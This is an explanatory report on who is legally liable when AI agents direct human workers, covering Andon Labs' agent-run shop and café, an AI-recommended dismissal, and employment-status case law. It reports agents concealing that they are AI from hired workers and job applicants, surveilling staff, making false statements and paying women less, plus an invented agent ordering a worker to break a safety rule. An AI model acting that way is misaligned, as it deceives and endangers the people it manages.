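# Who Answers for an AI Agent That Directs Human Workers

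## What does it mean for an AI agent to direct workers, and why is responsibility unclear?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions such as sending messages or payments without a person approving each one. Agents can now direct human workers, for example by texting a warehouse hand about the next job, filling a gap in tomorrow's rota or hiring someone for an afternoon. If an agent's instruction leads to an injury or a broken promise, somebody will want compensation. No legal system treats an AI agent as a person whom a court could order to pay, so the claim has to be made against a human being or a company, and usually several of them had some part in what happened.

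The deployer, the person or company that puts the agent to work for its own purposes, is closest to events. The developer is the company that trains the AI model the agent runs on. A storage firm or restaurant may never deal with the developer, because it buys a finished agent or management system from a vendor, which has often built it on a developer's model. A platform, an online marketplace or app that connects workers with those who want work done, is involved when the agent hires from outside the deployer's staff. Outsiders are people other than the worker and the deployer, such as customers or passers-by, who suffer harm or make a deal.

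### How an agent comes to give orders

An AI agent starts with a goal stated in ordinary language. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods are off limits, when the agent has to check back, or whether it may pass parts of the job to other people. The agent turns the goal into a plan and carries it out with tools, which are connections to other software, such as an email account, a payment card or the system that holds the staff rota. Without tools, the model can only produce text.

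In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe an agent as a combination of the model, the software around it (which holds its memory, tools, passwords and any approval steps), the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. An agent's ability to affect people depends at least as much on the parts around the model as on the model itself, so a weak model with broad credentials may be able to do more than a strong model with none. Authority also comes in degrees. An agent that drafts a rota for a manager to sign only makes a recommendation, while an agent that texts the rota to staff acts. Zhu and Cai place the people whom the agent affects outside these four parts because they may bear the consequences without having delegated anything. They argue that such people need their own ways to get notice, object and obtain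 a remedy.

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a "manager agent" could turn a plan into instructions for workers. The agent takes a high-level and often vague goal and splits it into a graph of tasks that shows which ones must wait for others. It assigns each task to a human or AI worker according to skills, availability and cost. It then reads logs and chat histories to follow progress, and when a task stalls it can rearrange the graph, reassign the work or write to the worker. The paper's mathematical model treats messaging a worker as the same kind of action as editing the task list. The human who set the goal watches and may step in, but does not approve each action.

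A safety rule can get lost in this design. The agent is rewarded for completing the work, weighted by the deployer's preferences for things like cost, speed and quality, and penalized for breaking a constraint. Masters and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which must always hold, from soft ones, which the agent may break at a penalty. Someone has to decide whether to enter a rule about heavy loads at all, and whether to make it hard or soft. In a simulated test on 20 workflows, manager agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 could finish the goal, keep to the constraints or work fast, but did not reliably do all three at once. Stronger models have followed GPT-5, so the scores are out of date. The tension between speed and rules will probably last longer, since it comes from the goal and not from any particular model.

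In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) writes that an AI agent can message workers, fill in forms and pay them once a user gives it a card number or a login for a marketplace such as Fiverr or Upwork, and that one new platform, RentAHuman, exists so that agents can do this. Krook also points out that the agent follows the developer's standing instructions on each request as well as the user's, so at least two sets of instructions shape the message a worker receives.

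### What is new compared with older management software

Software has directed workers for at least a decade. Researchers call this algorithmic management: the use of software to assign, monitor, pay, rank or discipline workers. A ride-hailing app picks the driver for each passenger, and warehouse systems set how fast staff must take goods off the shelves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats these systems as present-day cases of AI delegating to humans and cites a growing literature that links them to stress, health risks and worse jobs.

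Lawmakers have begun to write definitions wide enough to cover both AI agents and earlier management software. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy*. It covers systems "based on algorithms or on similar methods" that monitor or evaluate work or generate decisions about it, and an AI agent seems to fit. But the treaty's duties fall on the "digital labour platform", which it defines as a legal or natural person that organises or facilitates paid work at a customer's request. A firm whose agent runs its own warehouse staff does not obviously meet that definition. The treaty also will not bind anyone until twelve months after its second ratification.

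Older software that directs workers can give only the kinds of orders its designers chose in advance, such as offering a driver a ride at a set fare or showing a packer an hourly target. A ride-hailing app cannot offer a driver double fare for skipping a brake inspection unless a programmer has built that offer. An agent built on a language model receives an open-ended instruction and writes each message itself, so it can explain, coax, answer a question or promise something that nobody at the company had thought of. It can also recruit the person who will do the task, whereas older systems mostly assigned work to people who had already signed up.

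The difference between tools and agents is probably less sharp than Kolt's description of agents as "not mere tools, but actors" suggests. A tightly configured agent that only swaps shifts differs little from a scheduling program, and an agent may do much of its managing through an old rate-setting system.

Workers also may not treat an AI system's messages as suggestions. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, workers whose AI system acted as their manager said its outputs were presumed correct, and they had fewer chances to ask questions or negotiate exceptions than they had had with human managers. One participant said managers were frustrated with staff who ignored the system, because doing so "breaks everything for everyone else." These personal accounts cannot show how common the pattern is, but they suggest that an instruction can work as an order even if no one at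 the company decided to give the software authority over staff.

### What the law looks for

Compensation belongs to civil law, in which one party sues another, not criminal law, in which the state prosecutes. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for new technology, published a restatement of the English rules, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, explains in a summary, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, that liability has two broad sources. People take on some duties voluntarily, mainly by contract. The law imposes others on them whether or not they agreed, mainly through tort. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, usually for money.

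Negligence is the tort that matters most in accidents. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. Courts generally test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct.

Under negligence law, people answer for their own fault. A director who knows that a forklift's brakes have failed and keeps it in use is at fault. But the law can also make someone pay for another person's wrong without being at fault themselves. If a careful company's forklift driver carelessly runs into a visitor, the company pays because it employs the driver. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Its main form, respondeat superior, covers wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. It applies much less readily to independent contractors, who are hired to do work but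 are not employees, mainly because the hirer does not control how they do it. Under two further rules, a company can be bound by promises that someone seemed entitled to make for it (apparent authority) and can remain responsible for duties it has handed to others (non-delegable duty).

All of this requires a person on each side of the claim. The law treats a company as a person that can own money and be sued, but it does not treat software as one. Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that AI is not a legal person in English law. Kolt quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the law from 2006, whose drafters classed computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." The drafters limited this to "at present", and some scholars dispute it, but in December 2026 an injured worker still cannot sue an AI agent or collect money from one.

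### The responsibility gap

The worry that nobody may be answerable for what a machine does predates today's AI agents. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning they know the relevant facts and are free to choose otherwise. With an ordinary machine, the maker transfers control to the user through the operating manual. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, the user answers for the results; otherwise the maker does.

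A machine that learns fits neither half of this scheme. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from its camera which ground is easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not tell it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic even in 2004, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

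Unlike the Mars vehicle, most AI agents run on a model that the developer has finished training, so they do not usually rewrite themselves on the job. Their unpredictability comes from open-ended goals and from what they read while they work. The result is much the same, because neither the developer nor the user who prompted the agent can foresee what it will write to a given worker. Krook adds that an agent may depart from its instructions through its own errors or because a third party has planted text that redirects it. Krook also applies the business ethics problem of "many hands", in which so many people contributed to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible.

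It is doubtful how much of this applies to claims for compensation. Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the argument from control is much stronger for blame than for payment. An employer pays for the harm a careless driver causes at work, even though the employer wasn't driving. In a footnote about an office lift that learns, Matthias concedes that the maker might still be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers. Krook writes about criminal law, where a conviction normally requires a guilty mind, so the gap is wider there than in civil law.

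Philosophers have also disputed whether there is a responsibility gap. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists several, including Tigard, who holds that there is no gap once the concepts are clear, and List, who holds that an AI system might bear responsibility itself, as an organisation does. Holding the system responsible would do little for an injured worker unless it also had money to pay compensation. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* traces such gaps to the way people structure delegation across an organisation and its suppliers, rather than to the complexity of the machine. If that is right, contracts and job descriptions can create or close a gap.

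Even then, having someone liable on paper may not help the victim. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* distinguishes cases in which the law holds nobody liable, cases in which it holds the wrong party liable, such as the nearest human operator, and cases in which several parties are involved and each may escape liability. The UK taskforce is fairly confident that English law can cope, but, as the Law Gazette reported in July 2026, the taskforce expects that gaps may emerge over proving causation when autonomous systems make the decisions.

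### The case of Ana and Ben

Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, asks in *AI is hiring* who counts as the employer if a freelancer breaks an ankle in a warehouse while taking pictures of machinery for an AI agent. A slightly fuller invented case adds an outsider and a promise.

A storage firm puts an AI agent in charge of its loading bay. The firm bought the agent from a vendor, which built it on a developer's model. A manager tells the agent that every outgoing pallet has to leave by six that evening. The firm's safety rule requires two people to move a heavy pallet. By late afternoon the bay is behind schedule and only one worker, Ana, is free. The agent messages her to move the next pallet alone and promises her double pay for the shift. Nobody at the firm sees the message before it goes out. Ana moves the pallet, and it tips over, injuring her and Ben,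 a visiting driver waiting at the bay.

Everyone behind the agent can plausibly say that someone else made the decision. The manager set a lawful target and never told anyone to ignore the rule. The vendor can say that the firm chose the target and was supposed to load its own safety rules. The developer can say that it supplies a general-purpose model and knew nothing about this loading bay. All of them can point out that Ana moved the pallet.

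Ana may be on the firm's payroll, with a contract, a regular wage and a human supervisor who is elsewhere. Or the agent may have found her that morning on an online marketplace, agreed a fee for the day and sent her the address, and she has never spoken to anyone at the firm. In that case, the platform can also argue that it only introduced the two sides.

Three claims follow in either version:

- Ana wants compensation for her injury, from whoever has to answer for the order to work alone.
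- Ben wants compensation for his. He never saw the message and agreed to nothing with the agent, so his claim lies in tort.
- Ana wants the double pay. She did what the message asked, and the firm replies that no one with the power to raise her pay ever agreed to it.

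## What has happened when AI agents hired and managed people?

Ana and Ben are invented, but AI agents have already found workers online, interviewed job applicants and drawn up rotas. In August 2026, one recommended that a company dismiss an employee. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that lets AI agents run small businesses and publishes what goes wrong. The company chooses the experiments, employs the workers and usually gives the first account of events, so its reports are hardly independent.

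### Hiring someone for a single job

Early in 2026, Andon Labs asked its office agent, Bengt, to assemble a gym. Bengt had a computer with full internet access but could not do physical work, so it looked online for someone who could, and a worker arrived by the end of the week. Bengt phoned him with instructions, followed his progress through a camera, paid him about ten times the minimum wage and left him a good review. It did not tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching him.

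When Andon Labs called him afterwards, he said he had guessed from the voice on the phone. He thought it was funny and had no complaints. The company still regards both omissions as mistakes. This was one well-paid job that went smoothly, so it is weak evidence of how agents treat the people they hire. It resembles the version of Ana's case in which she has never spoken to anyone at the firm. Nobody was hurt, so nobody had to work out who would pay for an injury.

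RentAHuman, the platform that Krook describes, exists to make such hiring routine. People create profiles listing their skills, location and price. An agent connects through a programming interface, which lets software use the platform directly. It can search the profiles and message someone, or post a task with a price and wait for applicants. The platform holds the money until the worker shows that the job is done.

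Far more people signed up to the site than there were tasks. A study of 303 postings from February 2026 found that only about a third had come through the channels built for software, so many of the "agents" may have been people filling in a form. Some postings were for help with fraud or deception. A WIRED reporter who offered to work through the site that month earned nothing, and several of the tasks on offer were publicity for AI companies. Agents clearly have the means to hire people, but it is much less clear how often they use them. A worker who takes a task may also not know whose agent posted it, which makes it hard to say who the other party to the contract is.

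### A shop with an agent in charge

Andon Market is a longer test, in which an agent manages the same few people for months. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to spend, a company card and internet access, and instructed it to set up a shop there and run it at a profit. Luna decided the rest, including the brand, stock, prices, opening hours and staff. The shop opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games. Luna monitors it through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone. Customers pick up a wired telephone and tell Luna what they are buying.

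Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models, but not always on the same version. The Next Web identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), a story about the August dismissal, identifies it as Claude Opus 4.8. By 2 December, when the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED released *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a screen in the shop showed Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models have since overtaken those involved in the events of April and August, so some of the mistakes below may already be less likely.

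Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. According to The Next Web, the company did this because it believes nobody's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgement alone. Andon Labs both deploys Luna and employs the staff, so a worker with a grievance knows whom to sue.

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students who were curious about the experiment, because they had no retail experience. It did not always disclose that it was an AI unless the applicant asked. Luna wrote that being AI-operated is "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it might confuse candidates and put off good ones. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of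 Andon Labs' own April post, lists the inconsistent disclosure among the experiment's notable problems.

Nobody appears to have told Luna to hide anything. It had jobs to fill, honesty would probably have put off some applicants, and no firm rule seems to have required disclosure. A safety rule can go missing from a manager agent's goal in a similar way, but here the people who lost out were applicants, who had delegated nothing to the agent.

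Luna also bargained over pay. It offered the store lead, Felix, $21 an hour, and he negotiated it up to $24, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. An agent that settles each wage in a separate conversation can easily pay people differently for the same work. The local news site SFist reported in April that Luna was paying its female employees less.

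Scheduling went worse than hiring. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It has also cancelled shifts unexpectedly, leaving Andon Labs' human staff to work out how to pay the affected workers, who might lose those hours in an ordinary business. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site summarising a report from The Decoder, says Luna once approved a seven-day working week, which can entitle an employee to premium pay in California. As the employer, Andon Labs would owe any such pay even if nobody there had seen the rota.

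Luna also watched its staff through the cameras and tightened the shop's rules on phone use because of what it saw. Human managers restrict phone use too, but few could check the footage of every shift, as an agent in principle can. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, classes both the surveillance and the agent's false statements as harms that happened rather than risks. It also notes that Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake. Luna was looking for a painter for the shopfront, and The Next Web suspects that a drop-down menu of locations caused the error.

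In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee could not accept any form of payment because no one had authorised it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

It is hard to tell how much of this Luna did alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own voice that replies to sceptics, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, including staff schedules, most of them without human input. Harder matters, such as broken tools or uncertain strategy, go to "the Board". An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, though. A reporter for the news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), came away thinking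 that Luna still needs people to rubber-stamp whatever it decides. Both accounts could be partly right if people approve the large decisions and never see the small ones, such as the message about the pallet in Ana's case.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with a similar setup, managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. According to Fortune, in the company's businesses a lead agent acts as chief executive and directs other agents that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the advert, screened the CVs, interviewed by phone and made the offer.

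Mona's purchasing became a joke among the staff. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually put the strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and named it the "Hall of Shame".

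The oven incident is probably the closest parallel in these cases to the order Ana received. An agent proposed a method that could have hurt someone, and it did no harm because the people in the room knew it was dangerous and felt free to say so. Nothing else in the design seems to have prevented harm.

Mona also messaged staff outside their working hours and missed some of their requests for leave. Andon Labs' own figures, reported by TechFeed, show that the two agents approved all 26 requests for time off they received across the shop and the café, but that count may leave out requests the agents missed. The café passed a Swedish labour inspection, according to Fortune. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that by mid-May the café had spent most of a budget of just over $21,000 and taken about $5,700 in sales, but that the employees' jobs do not depend on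 a profit.

### The dismissal of August 2026

Andon Labs announced on 14 August that Luna had fired an employee of the San Francisco shop, the first firing by an AI boss that the company knew of. Time magazine covered the story the same day in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). The details show that "fired" overstates what Luna did.

Luna had written a staff handbook before the employee started. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could result in dismissal. The employee was late to 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

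By then the handbook had, in Andon Labs' words, "disappeared" from Luna's memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent that works for months has to keep notes and look them up. If nothing prompts it to look, a stored rule may have no effect on what it does. Luna formally recorded 6 of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. Andon Labs considers this typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting unprompted.

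*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems besides the employee's lateness. The employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed, then reversed its decision, and the employee bought them anyway. On another day the employee said they were going to the store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to mind the shop.

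The Next Web reports that Luna had responded to the lateness with months of escalating warnings and extra training, whereas The Star describes a lenient manager that routinely forgave it. Luna may well have done both, sending occasional warnings but never following up on them.

Someone at Andon Labs then told Luna to run "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit." Luna found the handbook and recommended a warning, which TechFeed describes as purely verbal and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes as formal. The person at Andon Labs replied that several formal conversations had already taken place, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole record, listed the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions and the general unreliability, and recommended dismissal. It also set out a milder alternative,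 a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised breaking the news in a conversation, so a human had to do it, according to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026).

Barmann's impression is that the humans led Luna to the decision, and the order of events supports this. The first prompt restored a rule that Luna had lost, but it also hinted at an answer, since managers seldom ask whether someone is "really the right fit" when they expect a yes. The second prompt supplied the fact that made a warning look inadequate. But many people would lose their jobs under a human manager for arriving late to 17 of 23 shifts, and Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, told reporters that a human would have acted much earlier. The dismissal may have been fair and still be little evidence of what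 Luna would have done alone. The people who reviewed the recommendation worked for the company that had prompted it, so their approval was a weak check.

If the employee sued, a court would have little difficulty deciding who was responsible. Andon Labs was the employer, saw the agent's recommendation before anything happened, and acted on it. Petersson said the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, but did not think it was. The Next Web observes that liability is harder to determine when nobody takes responsibility for the agent's decisions in this way.

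### The same case with other models

After the dismissal, Andon Labs replayed the scenario three times with each of seven AI models. According to TechFeed, four of them recommended dismissal in all three runs, and the more capable models tended to recommend it more consistently. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs did not explain why. A user on X then predicted that GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering its users, would not fire anyone. When Andon Labs tested it, GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20 percent of runs.

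Three runs per model are too few to reliably distinguish a model that always recommends dismissal from one that usually does. A model that recommended it four times out of five would still have about an even chance of doing so in all three runs. The replays also used a case that humans had already assembled, so they cannot show whether a stronger model would have noticed the lateness without help.

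Petersson said that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals," and that people may not want to live in a world where such models can fire them. The replays are consistent with that worry, but they could also reflect simple rule-following, because the handbook allowed dismissal for repeated lateness and better models are better at applying written rules to a long record. To tell the two apart, Andon Labs would need cases in which the rule conflicts with decent treatment, such as an employee who is late because a child is ill.

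The models were far less careful when looking for a replacement. The candidate looked under-qualified, had changed jobs often and had missed the first interview. Luna still recommended hiring, as did the models in all 21 replays, and in some replays they counted the job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded the models of the problems with the previous employee, they switched to checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. The models in 17 of the 21 replays also recommended hiring. Andon Labs then required at least one successful reference check, and the candidate did not get the job.

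The hiring replays are arguably more useful than the dismissal, which was a single event. Across 21 runs, agents using different models showed the same pattern of taking the cautious step mostly when a person had spelled it out. A deployer that expects ordinary prudence from an agent, about loads and lifting as well as references, should probably write it down as a condition.

### What the workers said

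Employees have described the shop very differently. One who had worked there part-time since the opening told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and that Luna was "a damn near non-entity." The dismissal of a colleague, whom he found unreliable and strange to work with, had not unsettled him. He worried more about Luna's failure to run a shop that made money. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which draws on Time's report, describes employees who found working under an AI boss "nauseating" and "disgusting." The shop has only ever had a handful of staff, all of whom agreed to join an odd experiment, so a single interview can make the overall impression better or worse.

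Felix, the store lead, told the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, in remarks that Slashdot quotes, that he almost seems to run the shop himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist." When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the message because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when staff need time off.

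Felix's freedom to ignore an order is unusual. The workers in *From Tool to Agent* had fewer chances to question an AI manager than a human one. At Andon Market, pay is guaranteed, the agent forgives nearly everything, and humans at the company make the final decision on anything serious. Ana cannot count on any of these protections when a message tells her to move a pallet before six.

The same leniency cost the shop money. Luna granted days off even when the shop had to close as a result, and it offered to lend an employee money, according to The Hustle. It did this despite being instructed to make a profit. The balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 in about five months, which Petersson put down to soft management and a lack of business sense. The screen that KQED photographed shows an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21. If that is the remaining balance, the losses have continued.

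Some AI agents are known to give in too easily to persuasion. Andon Labs had earlier worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, and staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a loss. A second phase with a better model and better tools brought in more revenue, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts and impostors. A manager that gives in to whoever is messaging it may be pleasant to work for, but it may give in just as readily to a supplier or customer whose wishes put the staff at risk. The reports from the shop and the café do not include such a case.

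In September 2026 Andon Labs announced that other people could use the system behind its experiments. The product, Pion, was then a research preview with a waiting list. It is an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously", with access to email, phone, banking and a web browser. A business that adopts Pion would be the deployer, and Andon Labs would become its vendor. The business and the law would determine whether it employs the workers itself, pays them for cancelled shifts or reads a dismissal before it goes out.

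## Is the person who takes the agent's orders an employee, and whose?

Most of the rules that could make the storage firm pay either protect employees or apply only when an employee caused the harm. If Ana handled the pallet carelessly, the firm is liable to Ben under respondeat superior if she is its employee, but usually not if she is an independent contractor. Her rights to minimum wage, overtime and paid leave also depend on whether she is an employee.

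Being an employee is not always an advantage after an accident. In most American states, an injured employee claims workers' compensation, insurance that pays without proof of fault but normally bars the employee from suing the employer. A contractor gets no such payment but can sue for negligence, and may win more than workers' compensation would pay, or may win nothing.

Each law also has its own definition of an employee, so the same person can be an employee in a wage claim and a contractor for tax purposes.

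### The control test

Under the traditional test, which judges developed case by case, employee status depends on whether the hirer has the right to control how the worker does the job, not just the result. A homeowner who wants a leak fixed by Friday specifies a result, while a plumbing company that tells its plumber which houses to visit, in what order and with which parts controls how the work is done. The right to control counts even if the company rarely uses it, so a skilled mechanic whom nobody supervises can still be an employee.

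Control is rarely the only factor. The Restatement (Second) of Agency, the 1958 predecessor of the summary that Kolt quotes, also lists the worker's skill, who supplies the tools and workplace, how long the relationship lasts, whether pay is by time or by the job, and whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business.

American wage law uses a wider test. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which sets the federal minimum wage and overtime, defines "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work." The US Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), a proposal from February, traces how the Supreme Court turned this definition into a test of "economic reality" in the 1940s. The test is whether workers are in business for themselves or depend on someone else's business for work.

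In *United States v. Silk* (1947), the Court held that men who unloaded coal for a coal company were its employees, because the company could supervise their simple tasks and they could gain or lose only by "the work of their hands" and simple tools. They were employees even though they came to the yard when they pleased and could work for others. The company's truck drivers were contractors, since they owned their trucks and hired their own helpers. The same day, in *Rutherford Food*, the Court held that meat boners in a slaughterhouse were employees, partly because they worked on the company's premises as one step in its production line.

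A right of control that exists only on paper may not be enough under this test. In *Bartels v. Birmingham*, decided a week later, a dance hall's contract gave it control over the bands it booked, and the Court still held that the hall did not employ the band leader.

### Control by software

Courts have readily treated an app's rules as control by the company behind it. When an Amsterdam court ruled for Uber drivers in 2021, it called algorithmic management a "modern relationship of authority", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court rules in favour of employee status* (2021), an entry in an EU agency's database of platform cases. A later court overturned that ruling because of the drivers' independence, not because it found that software cannot exercise authority.

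The argument for employment is that software can direct people more closely than a foreman can. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary on RentAHuman, argues that an arrangement looks more like employment the more exactly an algorithm specifies the task and the less room it leaves for judgement. Ratings and penalties strengthen the argument because they serve the same purpose as a supervisor's warnings.

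The argument against employee status is that someone who can log off between tasks, decline any job and work for a competitor the same afternoon is not obviously a subordinate. How much this freedom matters depends on the consequences of refusing work. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe research in a dozen countries in which drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusals could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

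An AI agent makes control harder to prove. A ride-hailing app penalises refusals under a written rule that a court can read, but an agent might plead with one worker, offer another double pay, and stop offering shifts to a third without ever stating a policy. A court would have to infer control from the messages and from who got work afterwards. Still, those messages are a record, which most workers don't have of a foreman's spoken orders.

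The firm could also object that it never chose to control anyone, because it gave the agent a target and the agent decided the rest. This defence looks weak because the traditional test is whether the firm has the right to control the worker. A firm that can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off has that right, even if it has never read the agent's messages.

Companies sometimes rely on day-to-day practice instead of contract wording. In *How DOL Rule Would Preserve App-Based Contractor Work*, Holecek, Kilberg and Kolesk (2026) welcome the principle that practice should outweigh the contract, so that a power a platform reserves but does not use counts for less. The same principle could hurt a deployer whose contract promises the worker complete independence but whose agent sends a message every ten minutes about what to lift next.

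### Conflicting rulings on Uber drivers

The UK Supreme Court gave the fullest reasoning on software control in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021). English law has a category called "worker", between employee and independent contractor, for people who personally perform work for someone who is not simply a customer of their business. Workers get the minimum wage and paid leave but not every right that employees have. Uber argued that it only supplied technology and booking services, and that each driver contracted directly with the passenger.

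The court unanimously disagreed. There was no written contract between the drivers and Uber London, the subsidiary that held the operating licence, so the judges inferred one from how the parties behaved. They also held that it is wrong in principle to start from the written agreements, because the legislation exists to protect people who have little say over their terms. Five findings supported the conclusion that the drivers worked for Uber:

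- Uber set the fare, and therefore the pay.
- Uber imposed the contract terms.
- Drivers who declined or cancelled too many trips lost access to the app for ten minutes.
- Passengers rated the drivers, and a low average led to warnings and eventually to the end of the relationship.
- Uber kept contact between driver and passenger to a minimum, so that drivers could not build up customers of their own.

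In practice, drivers could earn more only by working longer while meeting Uber's performance measures. The court also counted as working time all the time they were logged in, within their licensed area and willing to accept trips, not only the time they had a passenger. But the court in *Aslam* decided only that drivers were workers. It did not decide whether they were employees or whether Uber is liable when a driver runs someone over.

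The French Court of Cassation had gone further in March 2020 and held that an Uber driver was an employee. It reasoned that the driver had no clientele of his own, could not set his fares and did not choose the conditions of the service. Uber could adjust the fare if he took a poor route and disconnect him after repeated refusals. His freedom to decide when to log in did not change the result, because he was under Uber's direction once he did. Spain's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion that year about couriers for the delivery app Glovo.

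Later rulings have gone the other way, at least for Uber. In July 2025 the French court ruled against employee status, a reversal that JURIST links to changes Uber had made to its app. On 27 January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the 2021 Dutch ruling. According to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026), the court relied on the drivers' investment in their vehicles, their choice of hours, their freedom to reject rides and the financial risk they bore. Many also worked for several platforms at once.

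The Dutch ruling concerned six drivers who had joined Uber's appeal and were not a random sample (Insurance Journal, *Dutch Court Rules Uber Drivers Can Be Treated as Self-Employed*, 2026). The court did not find that every Uber driver is a contractor. It applied guidance the Dutch Supreme Court issued in February 2025, under which no factor ranks above the others and real entrepreneurship carries full weight. Two drivers who do identical tasks may therefore have different statuses, according to GGI, an alliance of law and accounting firms.

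Some of the conflict is only apparent. The British case concerned worker status, which is easier to establish than employment, and the French court was probably considering a different app in 2025 than in 2020. But the courts also disagree about what independence means. British drivers also supplied their own cars and chose their own hours, which the Dutch court took as signs of entrepreneurship, but the UK court still found the drivers dependent.

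The French reversal also suggests that a company can redesign its software to change the result of the test. This would be even easier with an AI agent, since a deployer could tell it in one sentence to phrase every order as a suggestion. Whether that changed the result should depend on what happened to workers who ignored the suggestions.

### Proposition 22 and the federal rules

A 2019 California law, AB5, put the "ABC" test into statute. To treat a worker as a contractor, the hirer must prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. If the hirer can't prove all three, the worker is an employee.

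Ride-hailing and delivery companies then sponsored Proposition 22, which voters approved in November 2020 after a $220 million campaign, according to Engadget's *UK Supreme Court rules that Uber should treat drivers as workers* (2021). The measure treats app-based drivers as contractors as long as the company does not set their hours, require them to accept any particular job, or stop them from working for competitors or in other occupations. In return, drivers get limited benefits, including a guarantee of 120 percent of the minimum wage for time spent on a job. The guarantee excludes time spent waiting for a job, which British drivers can count. The California Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024. The measure does not cover warehouse work, which remains under the ABC test.

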